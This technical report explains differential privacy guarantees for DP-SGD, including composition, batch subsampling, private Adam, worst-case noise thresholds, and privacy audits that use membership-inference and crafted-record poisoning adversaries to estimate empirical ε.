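# Worst-case and average-case privacy guarantees when an adversary sees the training updates

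## Background: the distinguishing game, sensitivity and noisy training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record in its input data. Researchers first applied it to published statistics such as counts and averages, and later to machine learning, where the result is a trained model. Neural networks need such a limit because they often have enough capacity to memorise details of single training examples, as Nasr, Song and colleagues point out in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021). An attacker may exploit this to test whether a known record was in the training data (membership inference) or to extract data the attacker never had. Private training counters both attacks by adding random noise while the model learns. The amount of noise needed depends on what the adversary can see and on whether the guarantee must hold in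 the worst case or only on average.

### The distinguishing game

The formal definition is based on a guessing game, which Nasr and colleagues divide into three roles. A crafter picks a dataset D and one further record, then adds that record to D to form a second dataset D′. A trainer, whom the adversary does not control, chooses one of the two datasets at random and trains a model on it. A distinguisher then receives both datasets, together with whatever the training process releases, and guesses which one the trainer used. The crafter and distinguisher together make up the adversary, who therefore knows every record that could have been used and is uncertain only about whether the extra one was.

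This favors the adversary, so a limit on success in this game also applies to any adversary who knows less. The limit also gives some protection against extraction. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) concentrates on membership because extracting a record appears to be harder than testing whether it was in the training data.

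Two datasets that differ by one record are neighbouring. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ (in either order) and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019) point out in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The datasets are fixed, and nobody has to assume that the data came from a particular distribution.

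ε limits how well the distinguisher can guess. If S is the set of outputs on which it answers "the record was in", the inequality caps the true-positive rate at e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. The trainer's random choice sets the initial odds at 1 to 1, and when δ = 0, no output can move them beyond e^ε to 1. An answer of "in" is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives this bound on precision. The bound is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. If ε is small, an adversary who starts out thinking membership unlikely stays close to that view. With ε = 1, for example, a prior of 1% can rise to about 2.7% at most.

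Large values of ε guarantee very little privacy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, observe that private training needed ε of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8 the ratio may reach about 3,000, and a guess could be right 99.97% of the time. Researchers use audits to test whether any real attack comes near that figure.

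The additive term δ allows for rare outputs on which the ratio has no useful bound. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows why δ has to be very small, using an algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody every time it runs. By their analysis, the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n.

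Differential privacy does not prevent every harm that can follow from a study. Suppose a clinical study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, and an insurer raises premiums for smokers in response. Alice, who smokes, pays more whether or not she took part. Differential privacy limits only how much her own record changes what others conclude about her.

### Sensitivity, the Gaussian mechanism and clipping

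Noise can hide a record only if it is large enough compared with the record's effect on the released quantity. Sensitivity is the largest change that one record can make to that quantity. The Gaussian mechanism releases the quantity plus noise drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is proportional to the sensitivity.

Nasr and colleagues use the example of a sum of numbers that all lie between −1 and 1. Adding or removing one number changes the sum by at most 1, and a textbook formula sets the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise at √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5 this is about 9.7, a small error in a total over 100,000 people. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) states the formula for ε below 1, and *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that the classical noise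 levels fail to give the promised guarantee when ε is large. According to *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), Gaussian noise cannot meet the definition with δ = 0 for any ε, because the ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit in the tails.

If the numbers are unbounded, noise with a fixed standard deviation s cannot hide which dataset was used. The adversary picks one dataset whose first entry is 2s and another whose first entry is −2s, with zeros everywhere else. The noisy sum is positive about 98% of the time in the first case and negative about 98% of the time in the second, so the adversary can guess the dataset from the sum's sign. Larger entries bring the success rate as close to 100% as the adversary likes. Raising s does not help, because the adversary can scale the entries to match.

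Training a neural network runs into exactly this problem. The quantity that each record contributes is a gradient, a vector that gives the direction and rate at which the model's error on that record changes with its parameters, and nobody can say in advance how long that vector will be. The remedy is clipping. For a chosen clipping norm C, the trainer replaces each record's gradient g by

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖),

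which leaves a gradient of length C or less as it is and shortens a longer one to length C without changing its direction. One record can then move the sum of gradients by at most C. (If neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of a record, the limit is 2C, since one gradient leaves as another arrives. Modi and colleagues note that guarantees under the two conventions often imply each other, up to a constant factor.)

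*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) distinguishes global from local sensitivity, where two datasets are neighbours if one can be obtained from the other by changing one record. The global sensitivity of a function f is the largest value of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbouring pairs. The local sensitivity at D is the largest value over the neighbours D′ of the actual dataset D. Global sensitivity is the maximum of local sensitivity over all datasets. For many functions it is far larger than the typical local value, which is why one might want to look at the data before choosing how much noise to add.

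Scaling noise to local sensitivity leaks information, however, because the amount of noise depends on the data. Take the median of eleven incomes, each between zero and one million. If seven are zero and four are one million, the median is zero and changing one income can't move it, so the local sensitivity is zero and the algorithm adds no noise. If six are zero and five are one million, the median is still zero, but changing one income can raise it to one million, so the algorithm adds an enormous amount of noise. These two datasets are neighbours, but the first always produces exactly zero and the second almost never does, so the adversary can tell them apart. Nissim and colleagues solve this by using a "smooth" upper bound on local sensitivity, which changes only slowly between neighbouring datasets. Clipping is simpler and fixes the global sensitivity at C, whatever the data. If a trainer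 instead scaled the noise to the longest gradient in a batch, the amount of noise would again depend on the data and leak information.

### One step of noisy training

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly draws a small batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD is the private version. Abadi and colleagues set out its standard form, in which step t, starting from parameters θ_t, runs as follows:

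1. Include each of the n records in the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of the error on each record in the batch, at the current parameters, and clip it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise Z_t, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size qn, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

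The update is θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η/qn) · (Σ clip(g_i) + Z_t). The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise to the largest contribution that any record can make. Each gradient must be clipped before the sum is taken. People who train without privacy concerns often clip too, but usually after averaging, which limits the length of the step but still lets one record determine most of it.

Two properties of differential privacy extend the guarantee from this noisy sum to a model. The first, post-processing, means that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the data again. The second, composition, means that several private releases are still private when taken together, even if each depends on the earlier ones. In the simplest accounting, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values.

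Noisy training adds noise at every step, even though the trainer may intend to publish only the finished model. Abadi and colleagues considered protecting just the final parameters, but in general nobody has a tight description of how those depend on a single record, and noise set by a worst-case estimate of the dependence would ruin the model. The most one record can change a sum of clipped gradients is known exactly, so it is easier to calibrate the noise for each sum. The drawback is that the resulting proof covers an adversary who reads every noisy sum, even if only the finished model is published.

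### What the adversary receives

Three levels of adversary access matter. In the first, the adversary sees the transcript, which is the full sequence of noisy updates or, equivalently, of iterates (the parameters after each step). Subtracting one iterate from the next and dividing out the learning rate recovers the update. In the second, called the hidden-state setting, the adversary sees only the final weights, and the intermediate iterates stay secret. In the third, the adversary can only query the finished model and read its answers.

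Researchers define the usual labels for these levels differently. Abadi and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if it can inspect the internals of a finished model, and treat reading intermediate training states as a further capability. Others include access to the intermediate states in the term, and Modi and colleagues avoid the term because the auditing literature applies it inconsistently. In this report, a white-box adversary sees the transcript, and a final-model adversary sees only the final weights.

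Each level contains the next, because the last iterate in the transcript is the final model, and anyone who holds the weights can run queries on them. By post-processing, a bound proved against the white-box adversary therefore holds against the other two, while a bound that relies on keeping information secret fails once that information is revealed. An adversary who sees the final weights but not the iterates is realistic. Developers expose the final weights to strangers whenever they install a model on users' phones, which was one reason the inventors of DP-SGD's standard form planned for hostile inspection of the parameters. Trainers can often keep the iterates secret by computing all the gradients themselves and publishing no checkpoints.

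### What a worst case ranges over

The phrase "worst case" bundles together several separate maxima. Modi and colleagues write the true privacy parameter of an algorithm A, at a given δ, as

ε*(δ) = log sup (Pr[A(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[A(D′) ∈ E],

where "sup" stands for the largest value, or the limit of the largest values, over all neighbouring pairs D and D′ and all output events E. A pair of neighbours fixes both a dataset and a record. For an algorithm that works in steps, the analysis of each step adds a further maximum over the earlier iterates, and the choice of what counts as an output sets the adversary's access.

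| What varies | In the worst case | With a weaker requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Any dataset, however contrived | The actual dataset, or a draw from a distribution |
| Record | The most exposed record | A record chosen at random |
| Earlier iterates | Any values the earlier steps could have released | The values that training typically produces |
| Output event | Any event, however rare | An average of the leakage over outputs |
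| Adversary's powers | Sees the transcript, controls the other records and can set gradients directly | Fewer powers, such as final weights or queries only |

An average can replace one of these maxima while the others remain. Local sensitivity removes a maximum without averaging, since it fixes the dataset and still takes the worst record. Abadi and colleagues use an average in their privacy proof. They define the privacy loss at an output as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets. They take the expected value of exp(λ × privacy loss) over the algorithm's outputs, then the maximum of this expectation over all earlier outputs and all neighbouring datasets. Because the exponential gives heavy weight to bad outputs, a standard inequality converts the result into an (ε, δ) guarantee for every event. The average is only a step in the calculation, and the final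 guarantee is as strong as any other with the same ε and δ.

Averaging over records weakens the guarantee further. The algorithm that publishes one random record exposes each person with probability only 1/n, so it would appear nearly harmless under a measure based on the average person's exposure. A milder version of this problem arises when one record is unusual. If nearly everyone in a dataset belongs to one age group, a single record from another group may affect the model far more than the rest do, and a low average would not show this.

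Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row limits the adversary's powers and involves no average. A guarantee against a final-model adversary can still hold for every dataset, record and event. Nasr and colleagues distinguish powers that the definition of differential privacy requires from powers that only the method of proof requires. The definition deliberately covers all datasets because earlier data-dependent notions of privacy had failed on data with many attributes. Proofs assumed access to the transcript because, in 2021, the only known analysis for general deep networks composed the privacy losses of the separate steps, as though each update had been published.

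### The measure μ

Values of ε are hard to compare because each is stated for a particular δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-9 protects better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5. A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a guarantee look much weaker than it is. For one private image classifier, they calculate that an attack with a false-positive rate of 10% can have a true-positive rate of at most 61%. The bound computed from only the model's ε at δ = 10^-5 is 99.95%.

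A better yardstick, which Dong and colleagues introduced, is the distance μ between two normal distributions with variance 1. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling any two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or from one centred at μ. At μ = 0 the two coincide and the adversary can only guess. The exact link to the older parameters is

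δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. One conversion is worth remembering: μ = 1 corresponds to ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10^-5. At that level the best possible attack with a false-positive rate of 1% catches about 9% of true members. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 or less as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 6 as promising almost nothing.

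μ usually describes DP-SGD's privacy well. Gomez and colleagues find that with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, a single μ overstates the adversary's maximum advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) by at most two percentage points. But μ can't always replace ε, because an algorithm may have no finite μ if all we know about it is one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero.

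For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One DP-SGD step that uses every record (q = 1) therefore has μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ. The proof also gives a distance for each pair of datasets, which is the actual change in the sum divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If a record's gradient has length C/10 at that step, the adversary has to distinguish two normal distributions that are only 1/(10σ) standard deviations apart. The distance is the full 1/σ when the record's gradient reaches the clipping norm C.

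## DP-SGD when every update is published

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that every noisy update is published. It bounds how much one record can change a single update, with the earlier iterates held fixed, and then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used this argument for convex problems in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014), and Abadi and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2016.

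Publishing the exact solution to even a simple convex problem can reveal a record. The median of a list of numbers, for example, can be one of the numbers themselves. The private algorithm of Bassily and colleagues takes about n² steps on a dataset of n records. In each step it picks one record at random, computes that record's gradient, adds Gaussian noise and moves the parameters. It outputs only the last iterate, but the privacy proof doesn't rely on the earlier ones being hidden and adds up the privacy loss from every step. The algorithm doesn't clip gradients, because the proof assumes that no record's gradient is longer than some constant L. In DP-SGD, the clipping norm C takes the place of L.

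### One step with the past held fixed

Take an adversary who has read every iterate up to θ_t and is about to receive θ_{t+1}. This adversary knows both candidate datasets as well as θ_t, and can therefore work out the clipped gradient of every record at θ_t. Records that belong to both datasets contribute the same gradients in either case, so they cancel in the comparison. The only difference left is the extra record's gradient, g(θ_t). If the trainer uses every record at every step, the distance μ between the two cases is therefore

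‖clip(g(θ_t))‖ / (σC) ≤ 1/σ.

The comparison would be harder to analyse if the iterates were secret. The extra record may have influenced the steps before t, so θ_t would have different distributions under D and D′. The other records' gradients depend on θ_t, so they would no longer cancel. Publishing θ_t gives the adversary more information, but it leaves the analyst with only the extra record's gradient to bound, which clipping does.

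The limit of 1/σ has to hold at every possible θ_t, because the Gaussian noise in earlier published updates can move the parameters anywhere, and the next gradient depends on where they are. Consider a model with a single parameter θ that predicts θx for an input x, with error ½(θx − y)². A record with x = 1 and y = 0 then has a gradient equal to θ. Let C = 1, and suppose the other records usually keep θ near 0.05, so that the record's gradient is usually a twentieth of C. Suppose the trainer therefore adds only a twentieth of the noise. If the noise at some step pushes θ to 1.2, the record's gradient grows to 1.2 and the trainer clips it to 1. The next update then contains the largest contribution a record can make, with only a twentieth of the noise that the limit requires.

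Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls some or all of the other training records, which can happen when the data is crowdsourced. Such an adversary could choose those records to steer training toward parameters at which the target's gradient has a large norm, rather than relying on chance.

Averaging over training paths would understate the risk. Suppose the record's gradient has length C/20 in 99% of runs and length C in the remaining 1%. The average length is about C/17, which looks harmless. But a white-box adversary can see which kind of run took place, and in the bad runs the distance is the full 1/σ. (A proof that follows each record's gradients along the realised path is possible, but it needs a different kind of accounting.)

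### Adding up the steps

The transcript's privacy loss is a sum of one term per step. Given θ_t and the dataset, the next iterate depends on nothing earlier, so the probability density of the whole transcript is a product of one-step densities, and

log [p(transcript | D) / p(transcript | D′)] = Σ_t log [p(θ_{t+1} | θ_t, D) / p(θ_{t+1} | θ_t, D′)].

What remains is to bound the distribution of this sum. Dong and colleagues found a simple rule for the measure μ. As *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) states it, suppose that the algorithm at step t is μ_t-Gaussian differentially private for every fixed value of the earlier outputs. Releasing all T outputs together is then μ-Gaussian differentially private with

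μ = √(μ_1² + … + μ_T²).

The one-step bound holds for every fixed value of the earlier outputs, as the composition rule requires. The rule is called adaptive because it allows each step to depend on the earlier outputs in any way. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) notes that the rule is also tight, meaning that no smaller value is valid for all adaptive sequences of such steps.

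For DP-SGD with full batches, every μ_t is 1/σ, so T published steps have

μ = √T/σ.

With σ = 10, a single step has μ = 0.1, and 100 steps have μ = 1, the level that Dong and colleagues call borderline. Running 400 steps would double μ to 2, unless the trainer also doubled σ.

A simple dataset attains this value. In it, the extra record's gradient has length C and points in the same direction at every step, and all other gradients are zero. The adversary measures each noisy sum along that direction and averages the T results. The average is centred at C if the record is present and at 0 if it is absent. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σC/√T, so the two cases are √T/σ standard deviations apart. Attacks on real networks also come close to the bound if the adversary is strong enough.

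Older accounting methods give a much larger ε for the same algorithm. In the example with σ = 10, one step has ε of about 0.45 at δ = 10^-7. Adding up 100 steps gives ε of about 45 at δ = 10^-5, whereas the exact value for μ = 1 is about 4.4. The sum is about ten times too large because it counts a high privacy loss at every step. The noise shifts the adversary's evidence toward the right answer at some steps and toward the wrong one at others.

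Bassily and colleagues used an intermediate result called strong composition. If each of T steps is ε-differentially private, the whole sequence satisfies (ε′, δ′) with

ε′ = √(2T ln(1/δ′)) · ε + Tε(e^ε − 1).

For small ε the first term dominates, so the total grows with √T instead of T. But the formula uses only the ε of each step, not the shape of the noise.

Abadi and colleagues replaced it with the moments accountant, which takes that shape into account. For each step, the accountant uses α(λ), the logarithm of the worst-case average of exp(λ × privacy loss) described earlier. These logarithms add up over steps to α_total(λ), even when the steps are adaptive. The accountant then converts the total into a guarantee by taking δ as the minimum over λ of exp(α_total(λ) − λε). Abadi and colleagues found that checking λ up to 32 was enough for their settings.

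With full batches, one step has α(λ) = λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²), so 100 steps with σ = 10 add up to λ(λ + 1)/2. Choosing λ = ε − ½ minimizes δ, giving δ = exp(−(ε − ½)²/2). For δ = 10^-5, ε is about 5.3, which is somewhat above the exact value of 4.4 and far below 45.

All of this assumes that the trainer fixes the number of steps and the noise level in advance. Abadi and colleagues do so because choosing privacy parameters during training, in response to earlier outputs, has its own risks. A trainer who wants to stop as soon as the model looks good enough needs an accounting method designed for that.

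### What random batches add

With full batches, every record contributes to every step. DP-SGD normally draws a random batch instead, and this gives more privacy for the same noise multiplier. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives two reasons. A record has no effect on the steps that leave it out, and an adversary who doesn't know which steps those are is less certain about the others too. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private on the batch it receives, and each record enters the batch independently with probability q, then the combined algorithm satisfies

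ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = qδ.

For q = 0.01, this reduces ε = 1 to about 0.017 and ε = 8 to about 3.4, a proportionally much smaller reduction. Sampling helps most when each step is already fairly private. If a step has so little noise that the record's contribution stands out, the adversary can often see whether the record was in the batch. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) develops a general method for deriving such bounds for several ways of sampling.

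Sampling allowed Bassily and colleagues to run n² steps. Their algorithm picks each record with probability 1/n, which divides the privacy loss of a step by roughly n. Strong composition over those steps multiplies the loss by roughly √(n²) = n, so the two factors cancel.

For DP-SGD, the accountant compares two distributions at each step. Both describe the noisy sum along the direction of the record's gradient, in units of C, after subtracting the other records' contributions. In the worst case, this value follows N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, if the record is not in the dataset. If the record is in the dataset, the value follows N(0, σ²) with probability 1 − q and N(1, σ²) with probability q. Abadi and colleagues compute the moments for this pair by numerical integration. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, they obtain ε = 1.26 at δ = 10^-5,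 while strong composition gives 9.34. After 40,000 steps, the two figures are 2.55 and 24.22.

The gain depends on keeping the batches secret. Return to the setting with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, in which a record takes part in about 100 steps. If the trainer publishes the membership of every batch along with the updates, the adversary can ignore all the other steps. A record that took part in exactly 100 steps then has μ = √100/4 = 2.5. If the batches stay secret, a formula by Dong and colleagues for long training runs, which Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, restate, gives

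μ ≈ √2 · q√T · √(e^{1/σ²} Φ(1.5/σ) + 3Φ(−0.5/σ) − 2),

or about 0.28. Publishing the batches would therefore multiply μ by about nine. The trainer can release the noisy updates but must withhold the lists of sampled records, and also the random seed that would let someone reconstruct them. (A seed that also generates the noise would give away the clipped sums themselves.)

The draws also have to be independent enough. For example, the sampling theorem excludes a scheme in which the trainer uses the entire dataset with probability q and no records otherwise. Each record still takes part with probability q, but the other records' gradients would usually reveal whether the dataset was used.

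Random batches reduce computation more than they reduce the noise needed for privacy. In the example, a batch holds 1% of the records, so the noise is 100 times larger relative to the sum of the gradients than it would be in a full batch with the same σ. A trainer with enough computing power could use every record at each step, raise σ from 4 to 400, and have the same noise in the averaged gradient. That would give μ = √10,000/400 = 0.25, about the same privacy as with sampling, but each step would process 100 times as many records.

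The proofs assume independent draws, but many real training runs shuffle the records and cut them into batches. Independent draws produce batches of varying size and require random access to the data, which is slow for large datasets. Abadi and colleagues shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent draws to simplify the analysis. Ertan and van Dijk report that most implementations still shuffle, and that the privacy figures published for them are computed for independent sampling. Chua and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling gives weaker provable guarantees, so these figures can understate the privacy loss.

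### Where to add the noise: the case of Adam

Sensitivity depends on which quantity receives the noise. Many people train networks with Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own learning rate. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients,

ν_t = β ν_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t²,

where g_t is the batch's average gradient and β is usually 0.999. After a correction for the early steps, when the average has not yet built up, it divides the step by √ν_t. Parameters with consistently small gradients thus take larger steps than they would under plain gradient descent. (Adam also averages the gradients themselves, which the example below leaves out.)

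The usual private version of Adam clips each record's gradient, adds noise to the sum, and passes the noisy result to Adam. The sensitivity of the sum stays at C. Adam computes its running average entirely from noisy gradients that the adversary has already seen, so given the transcript, the average is the same under both datasets. By post-processing, any further computation Adam does on the noisy gradients causes no additional privacy loss.

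This reduces accuracy, though. In *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025) calculate that for batches of size B, the noise adds about (σC/B)² to every entry of Adam's running average of squared gradients. Parameters with small gradients then look much like the rest, so Adam loses much of its ability to adapt to them.

It might seem natural to let Adam work with clean gradients and add noise to the finished update. Ganesh and colleagues use a one-parameter example to show why this fails. Suppose every gradient has been zero so far, and at step t a single record in the batch has a non-zero gradient. That gradient is the only contribution to the running average that Adam divides by, so its size cancels out. The resulting update is

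± √((1 − β^t)/(1 − β)),

which approaches about 32 for β = 0.999. Without the record the update would be zero. Clipping doesn't help, since a gradient of length C/1,000 produces the same update as one of length C. A larger batch doesn't help either, although it would normally dilute a single record's effect on the average.

The record also changes later updates, because its squared gradient stays in the running average ν. Suppose that late in training the record contributes an average gradient of 1, and that the next step's gradient is 0.01 and comes only from other records. That next update is about 0.3 with the record's contribution in ν and about 32 without it. The record's influence takes about 700 steps to fall by half. Noise added to the updates would have to cover all these changes together. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that this needs too much noise to be practical without a much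 finer analysis.

Another variant adds noise separately to the average gradient and to its square, which has sensitivity (2B − 1)C²/B². This avoids the upward bias in the running average, but because it releases two quantities at every step, each needs √2 times as much noise as it would alone to keep the same overall guarantee. The estimate of ν can also be negative.

Scale-then-privatize recovers most of the benefit of noising the update. The trainer multiplies each record's gradient by a factor based on the previous step's ν, clips the result to length C, adds noise to the sum, and then undoes the scaling. Because the factor comes only from noisy gradients already in the transcript, it is the same under both datasets, and the scaled sum has sensitivity C. Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on TinyBERT, a language model with a few million trainable parameters. It beat the usual private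 Adam, while most of the other variants did worse than private Adam. The tests were small, but the privacy argument applies to models of any size.

### How much noise the worst case requires

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk asked how small σ can be before a worst-case guarantee becomes nearly worthless, whereas most analyses start from a noise level and work out the privacy it gives. Their theorem covers one epoch (one pass through the data), in which the trainer shuffles the records and cuts them into T equal batches, so each record takes part in exactly one update. Neighbouring datasets have the same size, but where one has the extra record, the other has a placeholder with a gradient of zero, which keeps the sensitivity at C. The theorem also assumes that the extra record's clipped gradient has length C.

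The adversary sees every noisy update and knows the size of each batch. For each batch, it also receives the sum of all the clipped gradients except the extra record's. Subtracting this sum from the noisy update leaves either only noise or noise plus the extra record's clipped gradient. The adversary does not know which batch would contain the extra record.

This extra knowledge makes no difference in the worst case over datasets. If all the other records have zero gradients, their sum is zero and the adversary knows it anyway. For an ordinary dataset, it helps the adversary substantially, because an adversary who didn't know which records were in each batch would also be uncertain about the other records' gradients.

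After rescaling, the adversary has T numbers. If the extra record is absent, they all come from a standard normal distribution. If it is present, one of them, at a random position, has its centre shifted to 1/σ. Ertan and van Dijk use a simple test that answers "present" if the largest number exceeds a threshold. The largest of T standard normal values seldom exceeds √(2 ln T). If 1/σ is at least that large, a threshold of 1/σ catches the shifted number at least half the time and produces few false alarms. It follows that either

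σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln T),

or the adversary's best advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) is at least about

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln T)).

Ertan and van Dijk state the second condition as a distance between two curves. This distance equals the adversary's advantage divided by √2. An epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has 390 updates, which gives a noise threshold of 0.29. Below that threshold, the adversary's advantage is at least 44 percentage points. If the trainer instead draws each record independently with probability q = 1/T, the extra record has about a 37% chance of never being drawn, and the minimum advantage falls to about 28 points.

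The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and about 0.17 for LAION-5B (5.8 billion image-text pairs).

Noise at the threshold is still far too low for a meaningful guarantee. For the CIFAR-10 example, Ertan and van Dijk used an accountant by Chua and colleagues to calculate that ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch, 103.7 after ten and 219.2 after 25, at δ = 2 × 10^-5. The theorem alone implies only that ε is at least about 1 when the noise is below the threshold. This bound is weak because the theorem relies on a test with fairly frequent false alarms, while ε at a very small δ depends on much rarer outputs.

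They also trained models with noise set exactly at the threshold. On CIFAR-10, with shuffled batches of 128, the accuracy of a standard image network after 25 epochs fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. The accuracy of a text classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. They argue from these results that DP-SGD cannot offer both strong worst-case privacy and high accuracy.

The accuracy results are weaker evidence than the theorem. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for noiseless training and kept them when they added noise, although private training often works best with different settings. Accuracy also depends on the noise in the averaged gradient, which is σC divided by the batch size. With batches of 4,096, the threshold rises to 0.45, but the accuracy lost to noise after 25 epochs falls from about 39 points to about 6. This is partly because larger batches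 mean fewer updates, so even the noiseless model reaches only 54.5%.

Abadi and colleagues had already trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 6, about twenty times the threshold. It reached 73% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. They used batches of up to 4,000 and started from layers trained on a different public dataset. Their averaged gradients contained less noise relative to C than those in the experiment with batches of 128.

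Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed adversary, not to DP-SGD itself. The proof assumes an adversary who sees every update, can subtract every other record's contribution, and targets a record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm. To avoid the limit, they suggest changing the algorithm or requiring privacy only with high probability over the data, instead of for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

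## Six adversaries tested against the same training algorithm

The adversary in DP-SGD's privacy proof can read every update, control the other records, and set the target's gradient directly. Few real attackers can do all of this. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues tested six adversaries against DP-SGD, ranging from one who can only query the finished model to one with every power the proof allows. They measured the leakage with privacy audits, repeating the distinguishing game many times and using the adversary's error rates to compute a lower bound on ε.

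### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Let FP be the false-positive rate, the share of runs without the record in which the adversary answers "in". Let FN be the false-negative rate, the share of runs with the record in which it answers "out". The cap on the true-positive rate described earlier is then 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ. Swapping the two datasets gives 1 − FP ≤ e^ε · FN + δ. Solving both for ε gives

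ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP), ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN) }.

For example, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 80% catches 20% of members. Its true-positive rate is 20 times its false-positive rate, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A trainer's claim that ε = 2 would therefore be false.

The auditor estimates the two error rates from a limited number of runs, so a lucky streak could make an attack look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson method to find the highest value of each rate that is compatible with the observed count at 95% confidence. They put these upper limits into the formula in place of the observed rates.

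This caps the ε that an audit can certify. Suppose the adversary makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it. Each true error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the formula gives only ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6. No attack can certify a larger ε with that many trials. As Modi and colleagues point out, the cap grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Certifying ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs on each dataset without a mistake, which the noise in DP-SGD makes unlikely.

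*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits that check whether software keeps its promised ε from audits that estimate how much a given kind of adversary can learn. A result above the promised ε means there is an error in the code or the proof. A low result is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may leak little, the attack may be weak, or there may have been too few trials.

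### The 2021 experiment

Nasr and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (shopping records). They set the proved ε to values between 1 and 10 and repeated most attacks 1,000 times. The attacks with query access alone took 3,000 GPU hours.

| Adversary | What it inserts | What it sees | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | A random record | Answers of the finished model | Ordinary |
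| Fixed poisoning | One crafted record | The finished model | Ordinary |
| Fixed poisoning with iterates | One crafted record | Every iterate | Ordinary |
| Adaptive poisoning | A new crafted record at each step | Every iterate | Ordinary |
| Gradient attack | A gradient of its choice | Every iterate | Ordinary |
| Dataset attack | A gradient of its choice | Every update | Chosen by the adversary |

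The query-access adversary measures the finished model's error on the record and answers "in" if the error is low, because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 4, this attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates alone would give an ε of about 2.1, but they are based on only 17 and 2 cases in 1,000. Within the confidence limits, the true-positive rate could be as low as 1% and the false-positive rate as high as 0.7%, which gives an empirical ε of 0.31. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore comes from the small number of trials. On MNIST the attack did little better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike that one more image hardly changes the model.

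In fixed poisoning, the adversary trains its own models with the trainer's settings, then alters a record until those models have a large error on it. Training on such an unusual record changes a network more visibly than training on a typical one. The empirical ε rose on all three datasets, to roughly a tenth of the proved value.

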